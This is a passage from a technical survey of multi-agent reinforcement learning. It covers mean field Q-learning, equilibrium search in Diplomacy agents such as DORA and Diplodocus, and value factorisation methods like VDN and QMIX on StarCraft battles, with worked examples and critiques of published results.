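DNQ's pairwise critic needs a payoff matrix for every pair of agents, so the number of matrices still grows with the square of the population. Mean field Q-learning (MF-Q) uses one pairwise value function for all of an agent's neighbours, so the agent only needs to know how often they take each action. Yang, Luo and colleagues introduced the method in *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) and trained up to 1,000 agents at once. MF-Q does not use an equilibrium solver. Each agent responds to its neighbours' average behaviour, and these responses change that average.

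### From a joint action to an average

The derivation starts from an assumption. The value of a joint action to agent j is the average of its separate interactions with its N neighbours:

Qⱼ(s, a) = (1/N) Σ Qⱼ(s, aⱼ, aₖ)

with the sum over the neighbours k. Depending on the application, the neighbours may be the agents in adjacent cells or the whole population.

Yang and colleagues write each action as a vector with a 1 for the chosen action and 0 for every other. The average of the neighbours' vectors is the mean action ā, whose entries are the frequencies of the actions. Each neighbour deviates from it by δₖ = aₖ − ā. A Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point from its slope and curvature, gives

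Qⱼ(s, aⱼ, aₖ) = Qⱼ(s, aⱼ, ā) + slope · δₖ + ½Rₖ

The slope terms average to zero over the neighbours because deviations from an average sum to zero. That leaves Qⱼ(s, aⱼ, ā) plus half the average of the curvature terms Rₖ, which Yang and colleagues drop. They show that each Rₖ lies between −2M and 2M, where M is the maximum rate at which the slope can change, and they expect the terms to roughly cancel when neighbours are similar.

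The terms don't always cancel. Suppose actions are numbers, the pairwise value is aₖ², and half the neighbours choose −1 while the rest choose 1. The average pairwise value is 1, but the mean action is 0, where the pairwise value is 0.

With a finite list of actions, though, the pairwise function need not be curved, because it only has to be correct for each action on the list, and a linear function can always meet this requirement. In this example, an agent has 100 neighbours with five actions each.

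| Action | Neighbours taking it | Frequency | Pairwise value to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 40 | 0.40 | 2 |
| Left | 25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Stay | 20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Right | 10 | 0.10 | −1 |
| Down | 5 | 0.05 | −2 |

Averaging the 100 pairwise values gives 0.85, as does weighting the five values by their frequencies. The neighbours have 5¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁶⁹, joint actions, but the network needs only the five frequencies, and would need only five for 1,000 neighbours. The key assumption is therefore the first equation, in which the neighbours' effects add up and each effect depends on the neighbour's action, not its identity.

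A neural network can also relax the assumption that neighbours' effects add up, because it can learn any smooth function of their action frequencies. For example, it can learn that crowding hurts only once more than half the neighbours go the same way.

### Policies and averages that determine each other

The update has the same form as in Nash Q-learning, with a different next-state value:

Qⱼ(s, aⱼ, ā) ← (1 − α) Qⱼ(s, aⱼ, ā) + α [ rⱼ + γ Σ πⱼ(a′ | s′, ā′) Qⱼ(s′, a′, ā′) ]

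The sum runs over the agent's own actions a′. The policy favours actions with higher values:

πⱼ(a | s, ā) is proportional to exp(Qⱼ(s, a, ā) / T)

The temperature T controls how strongly the agent favors actions with higher Q-values. At a high temperature the agent acts almost at random, and near zero it nearly always takes the action with the highest Q-value.

The policy depends on the mean action, which depends on the neighbours' policies. Yang and colleagues handle this with a loop. Each agent uses the latest mean action of its neighbours to compute its policy, then draws an action, and the new actions give the mean actions for the next round. In practice, the loop runs once per step of the game, so agents respond to what their neighbours did in the previous step. This delay seems harmless, since the reward changed by about 1 per cent when Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-level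 Mean Field*, removed it from a later method of this kind.

Yang and colleagues illustrate the update with nine agents on a 3 × 3 grid that wraps around at the edges. Each agent goes up or down and earns between −2 and 2 depending on how many of its four neighbours do the same. An agent earns 2 if it and all its neighbours go down. With a learning rate of 0.1, a Q-table entry of 0.82 for this case rises to 0.82 + 0.1 × (2 − 0.82), or about 0.94.

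### A convergence theorem with borrowed conditions

Yang and colleagues state that the values converge to those of a Nash equilibrium in games with finitely many states. The theorem requires endless exploration, bounded rewards and a temperature that falls to zero. Every stage game during training must also have an equilibrium that is a global optimum or a saddle point. Tabular Nash Q-learning has the same condition, and the main step of the proof comes from Hu and Wellman. Averaging makes the values much easier to represent, but it does not extend the guarantee to more games. Yang and colleagues call the stage-game condition strong, but say that learning converged without it in practice.

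The new part of the proof, which concerns the loop between policies and mean actions, has a gap. According to the main text, the loop converges if the temperature is low enough, but the proof in the appendix works only if the temperature is high enough.

In the up-or-down game, where the loop settles depends on the starting point when the temperature is below 2. Suppose 75 per cent of the agents go up at the start, so that going up is worth 1 on average and going down is worth −1. At a temperature of 4, agents respond by going up with probability 0.62, then 0.56, and the loop settles at 0.5. At a temperature of 1, the probability rises to 0.88, then 0.95, and settles near 0.98. If 25 per cent go up at the start, the probability at that same temperature settles near 0.02.

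The theorem lets the temperature fall to zero, but the proof guarantees a single result only at higher temperatures. The proof therefore doesn't establish the theorem, though the theorem may still be true. High temperatures also lead to low rewards in this game, since agents that choose at random earn 0 on average, while agents that nearly all choose the same action earn almost 2. The theorem also has no term for the error from averaging, so it can hold exactly only where averaging introduces no error.

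### The 2018 experiments

In the Gaussian squeeze task, each agent picks a whole number from 0 to 9, and the group's reward depends on the total x:

x · exp(−(x − 400)² / 200²)

Yang and colleagues compared two mean field methods, MF-Q and its actor-critic version MF-AC, with independent Q-learning, two variants of it designed for coordination, and an actor-critic method whose critic takes every agent's action as input. With 100 agents, all the methods did very well. With 500 and 1,000 agents, only the mean field methods learned.

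The 100-agent result means little because agents choosing at random would already earn about 98 per cent of the maximum reward. Their choices total 450 on average, and the best total is about 445. With 500 agents, random choices total about 2,250, which earns almost no reward, so most agents have to learn to pick 0 or 1. This is a real test, but it suits the method perfectly, because an agent's own action and the mean action determine the total exactly if everyone counts as a neighbour.

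The second task was the Ising model, a simple model of magnetism in which each atom's spin points up or down and tends to match its neighbours. Yang and colleagues treated 400 spins on a 20 × 20 grid as agents and rewarded them for matching. The share of spins that ended up aligned was close to that in a standard physics simulation, and in both cases the spins stopped aligning at a temperature of about 1.2. The up-or-down game showed the same kind of change. The reward is a sum of identical pairwise terms, so the method's main assumption holds exactly here too.

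In the battle game, two armies of 64 agents fight on a grid, and an agent earns 5 for a kill and loses 0.1 when it is attacked or killed. The stage games probably meet neither of the theorem's conditions, because enemies can't all get their best outcomes at once and an agent suffers if its teammates stop helping. After 2,000 rounds of self-play, MF-Q clearly beat independent Q-learning. However, independent Q-learning beat MF-AC, so using the mean action didn't make up for a weaker learning method.

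Later comparisons differ on how much the mean action helps. In *Causal Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Pu and colleagues (2025) also found that MF-Q beat independent Q-learning with 64 agents on each side. Zheng and colleagues trained agents in a 128-agent battle, then tested them in larger battles without further training. They report these average rewards and standard deviations over three runs.

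| Method | 128 agents | 288 agents | 512 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 187 ± 66 | 138 ± 306 | 428 ± 542 |
| MF-Q | 174 ± 71 | 92 ± 108 | 176 ± 218 |
| Actor-critic | 306 ± 23 | 566 ± 182 | 964 ± 373 |
| MF-AC | 318 ± 29 | 551 ± 68 | 1,019 ± 145 |
| Zheng and colleagues' method | 397 ± 15 | 613 ± 170 | 1,189 ± 348 |

Adding the mean action made little difference to either basic method at 128 agents, and the actor-critic methods earned higher rewards than the Q-learning methods, the reverse of the 2018 ranking. This comparison uses rewards rather than head-to-head wins, and the spreads are large, but it is a good reason not to treat the original battle result as settled.

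### When it matters which neighbour acts

The mean action shows how many neighbours took each action but not which ones. Suppose a robot has two neighbours, and only one of them controls a gate. The robot's reward for moving forward is 10 if the controller presses its button and −10 if it doesn't. When exactly one neighbour presses, the mean action is the same whichever one it is. If both are equally likely, the robot learns that moving forward has a value of 0 in this case, although it could have worked out from the joint action whether to move.

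Distinct roles cause the same problem. A medic that heals while a soldier shoots gives the same average as a soldier that tries to heal while a medic shoots. Keeping separate action frequencies for each role fixes this, and three roles with five actions each need only 15 numbers. But an agent whose individual action matters, like the gate controller, needs its own role. If every agent needs its own role, the frequencies again describe the full joint action.

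Averaging can also obscure a single neighbour whose action is decisive. If 99 neighbours wait and one attacks, the frequency of attacking rises only from 0 to 0.01, and the network's output has to change sharply in response. In their monograph *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning*, Carmona and Laurière (2026) describe the approach as one for large populations of "weakly interacting" agents, which rules out such cases.

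Ma and colleagues try to fix this by weighting the neighbours. A neighbour gets more weight the more the agent's own policy would change if everyone did what that neighbour is doing. If attacking has an effect of 1, waiting has almost none, and a smoothing constant of 0.01 is added to each, the lone attacker gets about half the total weight instead of a hundredth.

Ma and colleagues trained this method with 64 agents per side and then tested it in larger battles. It won nearly every match against MF-Q trained with 100 agents per side, but 32 per cent of matches against MF-Q trained with 400. Random weights did worse than plain averaging, so the choice of weights matters. However, neighbours taking the same action always get the same weight, so the weighted average adds no information to the state and the plain average. Weighting makes rare, important actions easier to notice, but the robot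 can't tell from the average which neighbour pressed the button.

Zheng and colleagues instead group agents by what they observe and do, and update the groups during play. Each agent receives the average action of its own group and a weighted average of the other groups' actions. With 128 agents, the method earned 25 per cent more than MF-AC, the best of the older methods in the table. In the larger battles, its lead is small compared with the spread between runs. The grouping can separate roles that nobody defined in advance, but agents within a group remain interchangeable.

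### Counting states as well as actions

MF-Q also averages actions without recording the states the agents were in when they took them. The survey *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that this distinguishes MF-Q from mean field games, an older mathematical theory in which agents respond to the distribution of states.

*Mean-Field Sampling for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Anand, Karmarkar and Qu, 2024) counts agents by both state and action, which leads to the strongest guarantee among the successors to mean field Q-learning. If agents are identical, swapping two of them changes nothing, so a table based on the number of agents in each combination of state and action gives exactly the same values as the full table. But the table is still huge, because 100 agents with four states and five actions can be distributed in about 5 × 10²¹ ways.

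Anand and colleagues therefore learn values for only k agents. When acting, each agent randomly samples k − 1 others and treats them as the whole population. Sampling ten agents reduces the number of distributions to about 20 million. The bound on the loss compared with the best policy shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√k, regardless of the total number of agents, so halving it requires about four times as many sampled agents.

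This gives an explicit trade-off between computation and solution quality, in place of a theorem whose conditions are nearly impossible to check. But it applies only to agents that share a reward and affect one another through a central agent alone, so it does not cover equilibria between competitors. The experiments used only 8 and 50 agents.

For agents with their own interests, *Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning without Synchrony* (Shan Yang, 2026) uses the share of agents at each observation, which, unlike the mean action, is defined even when some agents are idle. Under certain conditions there is a single equilibrium, and the most an agent in a population of N can gain by deviating from it shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. One condition is, roughly, that crowding makes a state less valuable. This suits traffic and queues but excludes games like the up-or-down example, where agents want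 to do what everyone else does. The method adjusts policies directly instead of learning Q-values.

Even a perfect summary of the present population may not determine an action's value. Makkar, Unger and colleagues (2026) prove this with a two-step game in *Towards Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Massive Populations*. Two populations can look identical now but behave differently at the next step. For example, one may crowd onto a single road while the other spreads out, and an action that leads to that road is worth less in the first population. An action's value therefore depends on the population's whole future path.

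Makkar and colleagues also learn which summary to use instead of fixing it in advance. In their routing game, drivers have 400 combinations of journey and route, but delays depend only on the traffic on 56 road segments. With the same network size and training budget, their method, which learns a small summary, predicted rewards better and produced policies closer to equilibrium than methods that didn't fully use this structure. But the game lasts only one step, so it doesn't test how well the method copes when the population's behaviour changes later.

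## Diplomacy and sampled candidate actions

The board game Diplomacy has only seven players, but each has more possible actions than a computer can list. Mean field methods, which handle large numbers of agents by averaging their actions, wouldn't help because a single order can decide a battle. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu et al., 2021) keeps the equilibrium solver but gives it only a small sample of each player's actions.

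### The game

In Diplomacy, seven powers fight over a map of Europe with 75 locations, 34 of which are supply centres. A player who controls 18 centres wins. Each turn, all players simultaneously give one order to each of their units. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring location, help carry an army over water, or support another unit, including another player's. In the no-press version, players can't exchange messages, so they can signal their intentions only through their orders. If a game ends in a draw, each player's score is the square of their number of centres divided by the sum of all players' squares. Players with 16, 10 and 8 centres would score 61, 24 and 15 per cent.

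In Diplomacy, an action is a complete set of orders for a player's units. A unit has 26 valid orders on average and a player can have up to 17 units, so a player can have about 26¹⁷, or 10²⁴, actions. One player's actions alone are too many for a payoff table, which would also have to cover their combinations with the other six players' actions.

### Deep Nash Value Iteration

The method, Deep Nash Value Iteration, adapts Hu and Wellman's algorithm. It repeats the following steps as copies of the agent play one another.

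1. For each player, a policy network samples 250 actions, and the program keeps up to 50 of the most likely as candidates.
2. The program works out which position would follow from a combination of candidates, and a value network estimates each player's expected score from there. These estimates are the payoffs of the stage game.
3. A solver finds an approximate equilibrium σ of this game.
4. Each player draws an action from its part of σ or, one time in ten, picks a candidate at random. Exploration is more frequent in the first two turns.
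5. The value network trains towards the equilibrium value of the current state, and the policy network trains to copy σ.

The training target for the value of state s is

r(s) + γ Σ σ(a) V(f(s, a))

where f(s, a) is the position that follows joint action a, and the sum runs over the candidates' combinations. As in DQN, training uses a replay buffer and target networks.

The solver is regret matching, which plays the stage game against itself for 256 rounds. An action's regret is the total extra payoff a player would have received by playing that action in every round instead of its mixed strategy. In the next round, the player chooses among actions with positive regret in proportion to their regrets. If three actions have regrets of 6, 2 and −4, their probabilities become 3/4, 1/4 and 0. In two-player zero-sum games, the average strategies approach an equilibrium. They may not in games with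 more players, and Bakhtin and colleagues rely on earlier successes in six-player poker and Diplomacy.

The policy network learns with the same cross-entropy loss as the Nash Q-Network's policies, but it only suggests actions. The agent still runs the solver on every turn when it plays.

If each player has 50 candidate actions, there are 2,500 possible combinations for two players and almost 800 billion for seven, so the program estimates payoffs from a sample of combinations.

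### Finding actions the network misses

An action that the policy network never proposes can't enter an equilibrium, so the network never learns to propose it. In one game against a human, an early version of the agent had an army deep in enemy territory and rated its position as strong. Only two of the opponent's more than four million valid actions could dislodge the army and cut off its retreat to the east. The agent had not considered either, but human players quickly spotted them.

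The remedy adapts the double-oracle method, which solves a game with a few actions, looks for a better reply outside that set, adds it, and solves the game again. Suppose France and Austria each have two candidate actions. The table gives France's estimated chance of winning, and its last column is an Austrian action that the network missed.

| | Austria's first candidate | Austria's second candidate | Missed action |
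|---|---|---|---|
| **France's first candidate** | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| **France's second candidate** | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Without Austria's missed action, France plays its first candidate with probability 1/3 and has a 0.5 chance of winning. Against that strategy, the missed action would reduce France's chance to 0.37. Once the program adds the action, France's equilibrium chance falls to 0.44, which becomes the new training target if there is no discounting. Austria now plays the new action with probability 3/7, so the policy network learns to propose it.

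A full double oracle would check every action for the best reply, but Bakhtin and colleagues check a pool of 1,000 during training and 10,000 during play. To build the pool, the program takes an action that already has a high probability in the equilibrium, picks a random location on the map, and gives new random orders to the player's units next to that location. It adds the best action in the pool to the candidate actions if the gain exceeds a threshold, which is 0.04 of a win during training.

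Most local changes to a good action make more sense than a random set of orders. In a two-player version of the game, training with these changes raised the agent's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, from 927 to 1,023, a gap that corresponds to winning about 63 per cent of games. Drawing candidate actions at random from all legal actions raised the rating only to 956, barely distinguishable from no improvement.

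*CyGym* (2025) takes a related approach to cyber defence, where an action can involve any subset of a network's devices. It adds whole policies, as PSRO does, but uses a learned Q-function to guide the search for good combinations of devices.

### The need for known rules

Ordinary Q-learning needs only the transition that happened, while Deep Nash Value Iteration also needs the positions that would have followed thousands of joint actions nobody played. In Diplomacy, a simulator can compute these positions because the rules are known and deterministic.

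Knowing the rules also removes the need for a network that takes or outputs joint actions. The reward depends only on the position reached, so the value of a joint action is the value of the next position, and the value network needs only one output per player. If chance affected the outcome, the program would have to average over the possible next positions. If the rules were unknown, it would first have to learn a model of the game, and that model's errors would also affect the solver's results.

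Bakhtin and colleagues prove that a table-based version converges to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games with deterministic transitions. The proof assumes that every legal action is a candidate and that exploration can reach all of them, but the practical method does not meet these assumptions.

### Stronger than experts, but exploitable

Bakhtin and colleagues combined value iteration with the double-oracle step in an agent called DORA, which learned without human games. They first trained it on France vs. Austria, a popular two-player version of Diplomacy that uses the full map. Training took about a week on 192 graphics processors, all but four of which generated games through play and search instead of updating the networks.

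Five leading players, including the top-ranked player on a major Diplomacy website, played 26 official games against DORA after practising as much as they liked. DORA won all 13 games as Austria and averaged 73 per cent as France, the harder side. It averaged 87 per cent overall, or 78 per cent after a correction for luck in its random choices.

DORA was still far from an equilibrium. A standard actor-critic learner trained against a frozen copy of DORA won 77 per cent of games. A stronger exploiter started from DORA's own networks and continued the same training, but solved only for its own best reply. It won 90.5 per cent of games, or 85.8 per cent when DORA also used the double-oracle step during play. Unlike a human opponent, this exploiter could look up the probabilities of DORA's actions before each move. The actor-critic learner treated DORA as a black box, so its 77 per cent is a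 better indication of what a patient opponent could achieve.

### Seven players and incompatible conventions

In the seven-player game, one agent plays against six copies of another. If the two agents are equally good, the single agent should average a score of 1/7, or 14.3 per cent. DipNet imitates human games, and SearchBot adds an equilibrium search to networks trained on human games. The human-initialised agent also used Deep Nash Value Iteration, but it started from human data, and a fixed network trained on human games proposed its actions during training.

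| Other agent | One DORA against six copies of it | One copy of it against six DORAs |
|---|---|---|
| DipNet | 22.8% | 0.0% |
| SearchBot | 11.0% | 1.1% |
| Human-initialised agent | 2.2% | 3.2% |
| DORA from a second training run | 7.5% | 3.2% |

A single DORA scores slightly less than an equal share against six SearchBots, but a single SearchBot scores almost nothing against six DORAs. The last row shows that agents from two runs of the same method each do badly against six copies of the other. A weaker player from one run would not explain this, because the other run's agent should then have scored above 14.3 per cent against six copies of it.

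The likely reason is that Diplomacy rewards precise cooperation. Two players attacking a third have to agree on who moves and who supports, and a support order works only if it matches the other player's move. As in the left-right game, several choices may work equally well, but only if both players make the same one. Such a choice is a convention. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026), following the philosopher David Lewis, describes a convention as a self-sustaining pattern that settles a coordination problem.

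In the grid worlds, two networks in the same training run could select different equilibria. DORA's copies share their networks and coordinate well with each other, so self-play hides the equilibrium selection problem without solving it, and the problem appears only when they play with other agents.

More self-play can lower an agent's score. Against six SearchBots, the human-initialised agent scored 36.3 per cent after 50,000 training updates, well above an equal share, but 28.4 per cent after 300,000.

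Bakhtin and colleagues call their results the first strong evidence of multiple equilibria in Diplomacy. The results come from only two DORA runs, but they are strong evidence of incompatible conventions. They are weaker evidence that these conventions are equilibria, because, as *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) explains, games of one against six show whether a particular outsider can succeed in a population. An equilibrium has to withstand every possible outsider, and the DORA paper reports trained exploiters only for the two-player game.

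### Anchoring the search to human play

Jacob and colleagues developed a way to keep an agent's conventions close to human ones. Their algorithm, piKL, searches for an equilibrium in which each player maximises

uᵢ(π) − λ KL(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ)

where uᵢ is the player's expected payoff, τᵢ is a policy that imitates human players, and the KL term (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the player's policy πᵢ departs from it. The resulting probability of action a is proportional to

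τᵢ(a) exp(Qᵢ(a) / λ)

with Qᵢ(a) the action's average payoff against the other players.

Suppose people choose order A 90 per cent of the time and order B 10 per cent, but B is worth 0.05 more. The agent plays B 15 per cent of the time with λ = 0.1 and 94 per cent with λ = 0.01. If the two orders are worth the same, it keeps the human proportions for any λ. The agent can therefore correct human mistakes and still follow human habits where several choices are equally good.

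With λ = 0.1, piKL predicted human orders about as accurately as pure imitation and scored 1.4 times as much against six imitators. With λ = 0.001, it scored slightly more and predicted human orders better than the same kind of search without an anchor. DORA predicted only 29.1 per cent of human orders.

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu et al., 2022) replaces regret matching in DORA's training loop with a version of piKL. The new agent, Diplodocus, assumes players differ in how closely they follow human habits, so it draws each player's λ from a range of values. It uses a low λ for its own moves, so it can anticipate ordinary human play without having to imitate it.

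They tested two versions in a tournament with 62 people. Each of the 200 games had one anonymous agent and six humans.

| Agent | Average score over 50 games | Rank among 43 regular participants |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 3 |
| Best response to the imitation policy | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 32 |

The tournament's standard errors of 3 to 4 percentage points are too large to establish that Diplodocus is better than the best humans, or clearly better than the best-response agent. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much more convincing. DORA still scored close to an equal share, so its conventions removed most of its advantage but left it able to compete. One expert who reviewed its games without knowing which agent had played them wrote that it "seems to misjudge what humans are likely to do".

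An agent with an anchor can still make unfamiliar moves. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the Diplomacy expert Markus Zijlstra says that Diplodocus often abandoned areas that people would consider vital to push into more defensible ones. He suspects that experienced players could raise their average scores by doing the same.

Cicero, an agent for the full game, including messages between players, combined a language model with self-play that penalised departures from human behaviour. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues entered it anonymously in 40 online games in 2022 (*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*). It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10 per cent of participants who played more than one game.

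### Language models and shared conventions

*DipLLM* (Xu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a general-purpose language model on action values that the piKL solver computed in games played by DipNet. The model chooses orders one unit at a time, given its earlier choices, so it picks from about 26 options at each step instead of from every combination. In no-press games among a mixed group of agents, it scored 23.0 per cent, compared with 20.8 for Cicero, 6.6 for a human-initialised Deep Nash Value Iteration agent and 5.7 for DORA.

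These agents all played without search, which handicapped DORA because its policy network was meant only to supply candidates. However, DipLLM also won more than an equal share of games against six Cicero agents that did use search. Against six copies of DipNet, the fine-tuned model scored 29.4 per cent when it chose orders one at a time, but only 0.8 per cent when it had to produce them all at once. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) has general language models play the full game, including messages, with no training specific to Diplomacy.

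Anchoring has also been useful in other settings. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) used it to train agents that played much better than pure imitators but could still cooperate with them. *SPACeR* (2025) and *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) apply similar penalties to simulated driving.

Self-play doesn't always lead to private conventions. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), separately trained driving agents did about as well with one another as with copies of themselves. Driving may have fewer equally good conventions than Diplomacy. When partners have different conventions, an agent can try to influence which one they use. *ConventionPlay* (2026) trains an agent to test whether its partner can adapt. If the partner can, the agent keeps signalling the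 more valuable convention instead of immediately adopting the partner's.

In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), different coding agents (language models that write programs) separately wrote policies for two cooperative games, Overcooked V2 and Yokai. These policies worked together better than those of the best earlier method, and the pairing of GPT-6 Astra with Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest. The models may share enough background knowledge to settle on similar conventions without training together. Given a written description of a convention that human Hanabi players use, Claude Fable also wrote a policy that scored 20.25 with a bot following that convention, close to the 21.05 that the bot scores with copies of itself.

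## StarCraft combat tasks learned without an equilibrium solver

Agents that share a reward can also develop conventions without computing an equilibrium, as long as they train together. Researchers have often tested this on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues introduced it in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019) because most papers on cooperative agents used one-off toy problems, which made progress hard to measure.

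### The battles and the win rate

Each agent controls one unit, such as a soldier, and the game's own scripted program controls the enemy. The 14 battles have between 2 and 27 agents. An agent sees units within a distance of 9 and can shoot those within 6. At each step it can move in one of four directions, stop, or attack a particular enemy. The number of actions grows with the number of enemies and ranges from 7 to 70 across the battles. In the battle with the most agents, 27 marines face 30, and each agent has 36 actions (including doing nothing, the only option for a dead unit). The agents together have 36²⁷, or about 10⁴², joint actions, which is far too many for a payoff table.

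All the agents receive the same reward, which depends on the damage they do, with bonuses of 10 for each kill and 200 for winning. To measure progress, Samvelyan and colleagues paused training every 10,000 steps and ran 32 test battles without random exploration. The win rate is the share of these battles in which the agents kill every enemy before time runs out. Samvelyan and colleagues recommend reporting the median win rate over five training runs.

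During training, an algorithm may use the full state and every agent's observations, but in the test battles each agent must act only on what it has observed itself.

### Correcting for old experience

With independent Q-learning, the simplest approach, each agent's replay buffer mixes experience from different stages of its teammates' learning. Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues tested two remedies for this in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), using an earlier StarCraft game with three marines against three and five against five.

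One remedy, importance weighting, gives each stored transition a weight that depends on how likely the teammates would be to act the same way now:

weight = π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) now / π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) when stored

In the left-right game, suppose the partner went left with probability 0.8 when all the data in the buffer was collected, and now goes left with probability 0.3. Transitions in which the partner went left get a weight of 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375, and those in which it went right get 0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5. The weighted average reward is then 0.8 × 0.375 × 10 = 3 for Left and 0.2 × 3.5 × 10 = 7 for Right, which are the correct values for the partner's current behavior.

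Late in training, when the agents rarely explore, most stored joint actions are very unlikely under the current policies, so most weights are close to zero and few transitions contribute much. Foerster and colleagues also kept the weights between 0.01 and 2 to stop a few large ones from dominating, but this makes the estimates less accurate. In the example, this limit would change 3 and 7 to about 4.3 and 5.7.

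The other remedy, a fingerprint, adds the training iteration and the exploration rate at the time of each experience to the network's input. The network can then learn that Left was worth 8 early in training and is worth 3 now, instead of averaging the two. The teammates' full policies would be far too large to use as an input, but these two numbers are enough to show when an experience was collected.

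Agents without a replay buffer did poorly in every test. Those with an ordinary buffer did better, even though its contents were outdated. Fingerprints helped a great deal when the network saw only the current observation, while importance weights helped slightly. Using both brought no further benefit.

The gains were smaller for recurrent networks, which keep a memory of the episode so far, and neither remedy helped them in the three-marine battle. These networks can partly tell when in training an experience was collected without a fingerprint, because teammates that move erratically are probably early in training.

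### One joint value from many individual values

Dating an experience doesn't show an agent how much its own action contributed to the team's reward. Value factorisation tackles this by building the value of a joint action out of one value per agent. In value decomposition networks (VDN), the method of *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017), the joint value is a sum:

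Q(a) = Q₁(a₁) + Q₂(a₂) + … + Q_N(a_N)

where each Qᵢ also depends on what agent i has observed. Suppose agent 1 values attacking at 3 and retreating at 1, while agent 2 values attacking at 2 and retreating at 5.

| Joint value | Agent 2 attacks | Agent 2 retreats |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 attacks** | 3 + 2 = 5 | 3 + 5 = 8 |
| **Agent 1 retreats** | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 + 5 = 6 |

The best joint action is worth 8, and each agent can find its part of that action by choosing the action it values most highly. Training uses the same target as a central controller, but with 27 agents and 36 actions each, finding the maximum joint value for that target requires checking 27 × 36 = 972 values instead of about 10⁴².

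Many team rewards are not sums. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give this example.

| Team reward | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays A** | 0 | 1 |
| **Agent 1 plays B** | 1 | 8 |

The closest sum gives the best joint action a value of 6.5 instead of 8. When agent 1 could first choose between this game and a guaranteed reward of 7, VDN's agents took the 7.

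The QMIX method replaces the sum with a neural network called a mixing network. This network is monotonic, meaning that raising one agent's value never lowers the joint value. Each agent's own best action therefore still forms part of the best joint action. In the example, each agent can value A at 0 and B at 1, and the mixing network then only has to turn totals of 0, 1 and 2 into 0, 1 and 8. QMIX learned the correct values and chose the game worth 8.

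Keeping the mixing network's weights non-negative guarantees this. Other networks compute those weights from the full state, so the same individual values can combine differently in different situations. The agents need none of these networks after training.

Samvelyan and colleagues compared the methods with a scripted rule in which the whole team attacks the nearest enemy until it dies. The table gives win rates in per cent, and the last row gives their average over all 14 battles.

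| Battle | Independent Q-learning | VDN | QMIX | Scripted rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 stalkers and 3 zealots on each side | 75 | 97 | 99 | 90 |
| 3 stalkers and 5 zealots on each side | 10 | 84 | 97 | 42 |
| 20 zerglings and 4 banelings on each side | 99 | 94 | 85 | 43 |
| 5 marines against 6 | 49 | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| 10 mixed units against 12 | 0 | 1 | 69 | 0 |
| 27 marines against 30 | 0 | 0 | 49 | 0 |
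| 6 zealots against 24 zerglings | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average of all 14 battles | 31 | 53 | 65 | 19 |

Independent Q-learning never won in five of the 14 battles, and in three others it did worse than the scripted rule. Its agents all shared one network, which took each agent's number as an extra input, and VDN and QMIX did the same. Sharing a network is standard practice in these StarCraft tasks, although it had badly hurt the performance of the independent learners in the grid worlds.

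### When the best action depends on the partner

A monotonic network requires each agent to rank its own actions in the same order whatever the others do. The left-right game breaks this rule because going left is better only if the partner also goes left. The closest monotonic approximation assigns one matching pair its true value of 10 and each of the other three joint actions 3.3. This undervalues the other matching pair, but it also makes both agents prefer the same side, which in effect selects an equilibrium.

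Penalties for failed coordination cause more trouble. *Weighted QMIX* (Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020) uses this game, in which both agents receive the reward shown.

| Team reward | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays A** | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| **Agent 1 plays B** | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays C** | −12 | 0 | 0 |

If agent 2 plays A, agent 1 does better with A (8) than with B (−12). If agent 2 plays B, agent 1 does better with B (0) than with A (−12). No monotonic combination can represent both preferences.

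According to Rashid and colleagues, the closest monotonic approximation values the best joint action at −12 and the other eight correctly, so the agents avoid A. But a different monotonic approximation is closer. Theirs has a squared error of 20² = 400, while valuing the best joint action at 8 and all the others at −6 has a squared error of 8 × 6² = 288 and leads the agents to choose the best joint action.

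The argument does work with a larger penalty. If the penalty is −20, any approximation that ranks A first has an error of at least 800. One that ranks A last and values all five joint actions that include it at −14.4 has an error of about 627. The closest approximation therefore leads the agents to choose B or C, where they earn 0 instead of 8.

Independent learners have a similar weakness even with the original penalty. Against a partner that picks at random, A yields (8 − 12 − 12) / 3 = −5.3 on average and B yields −4, so an agent early in training will learn to avoid A.

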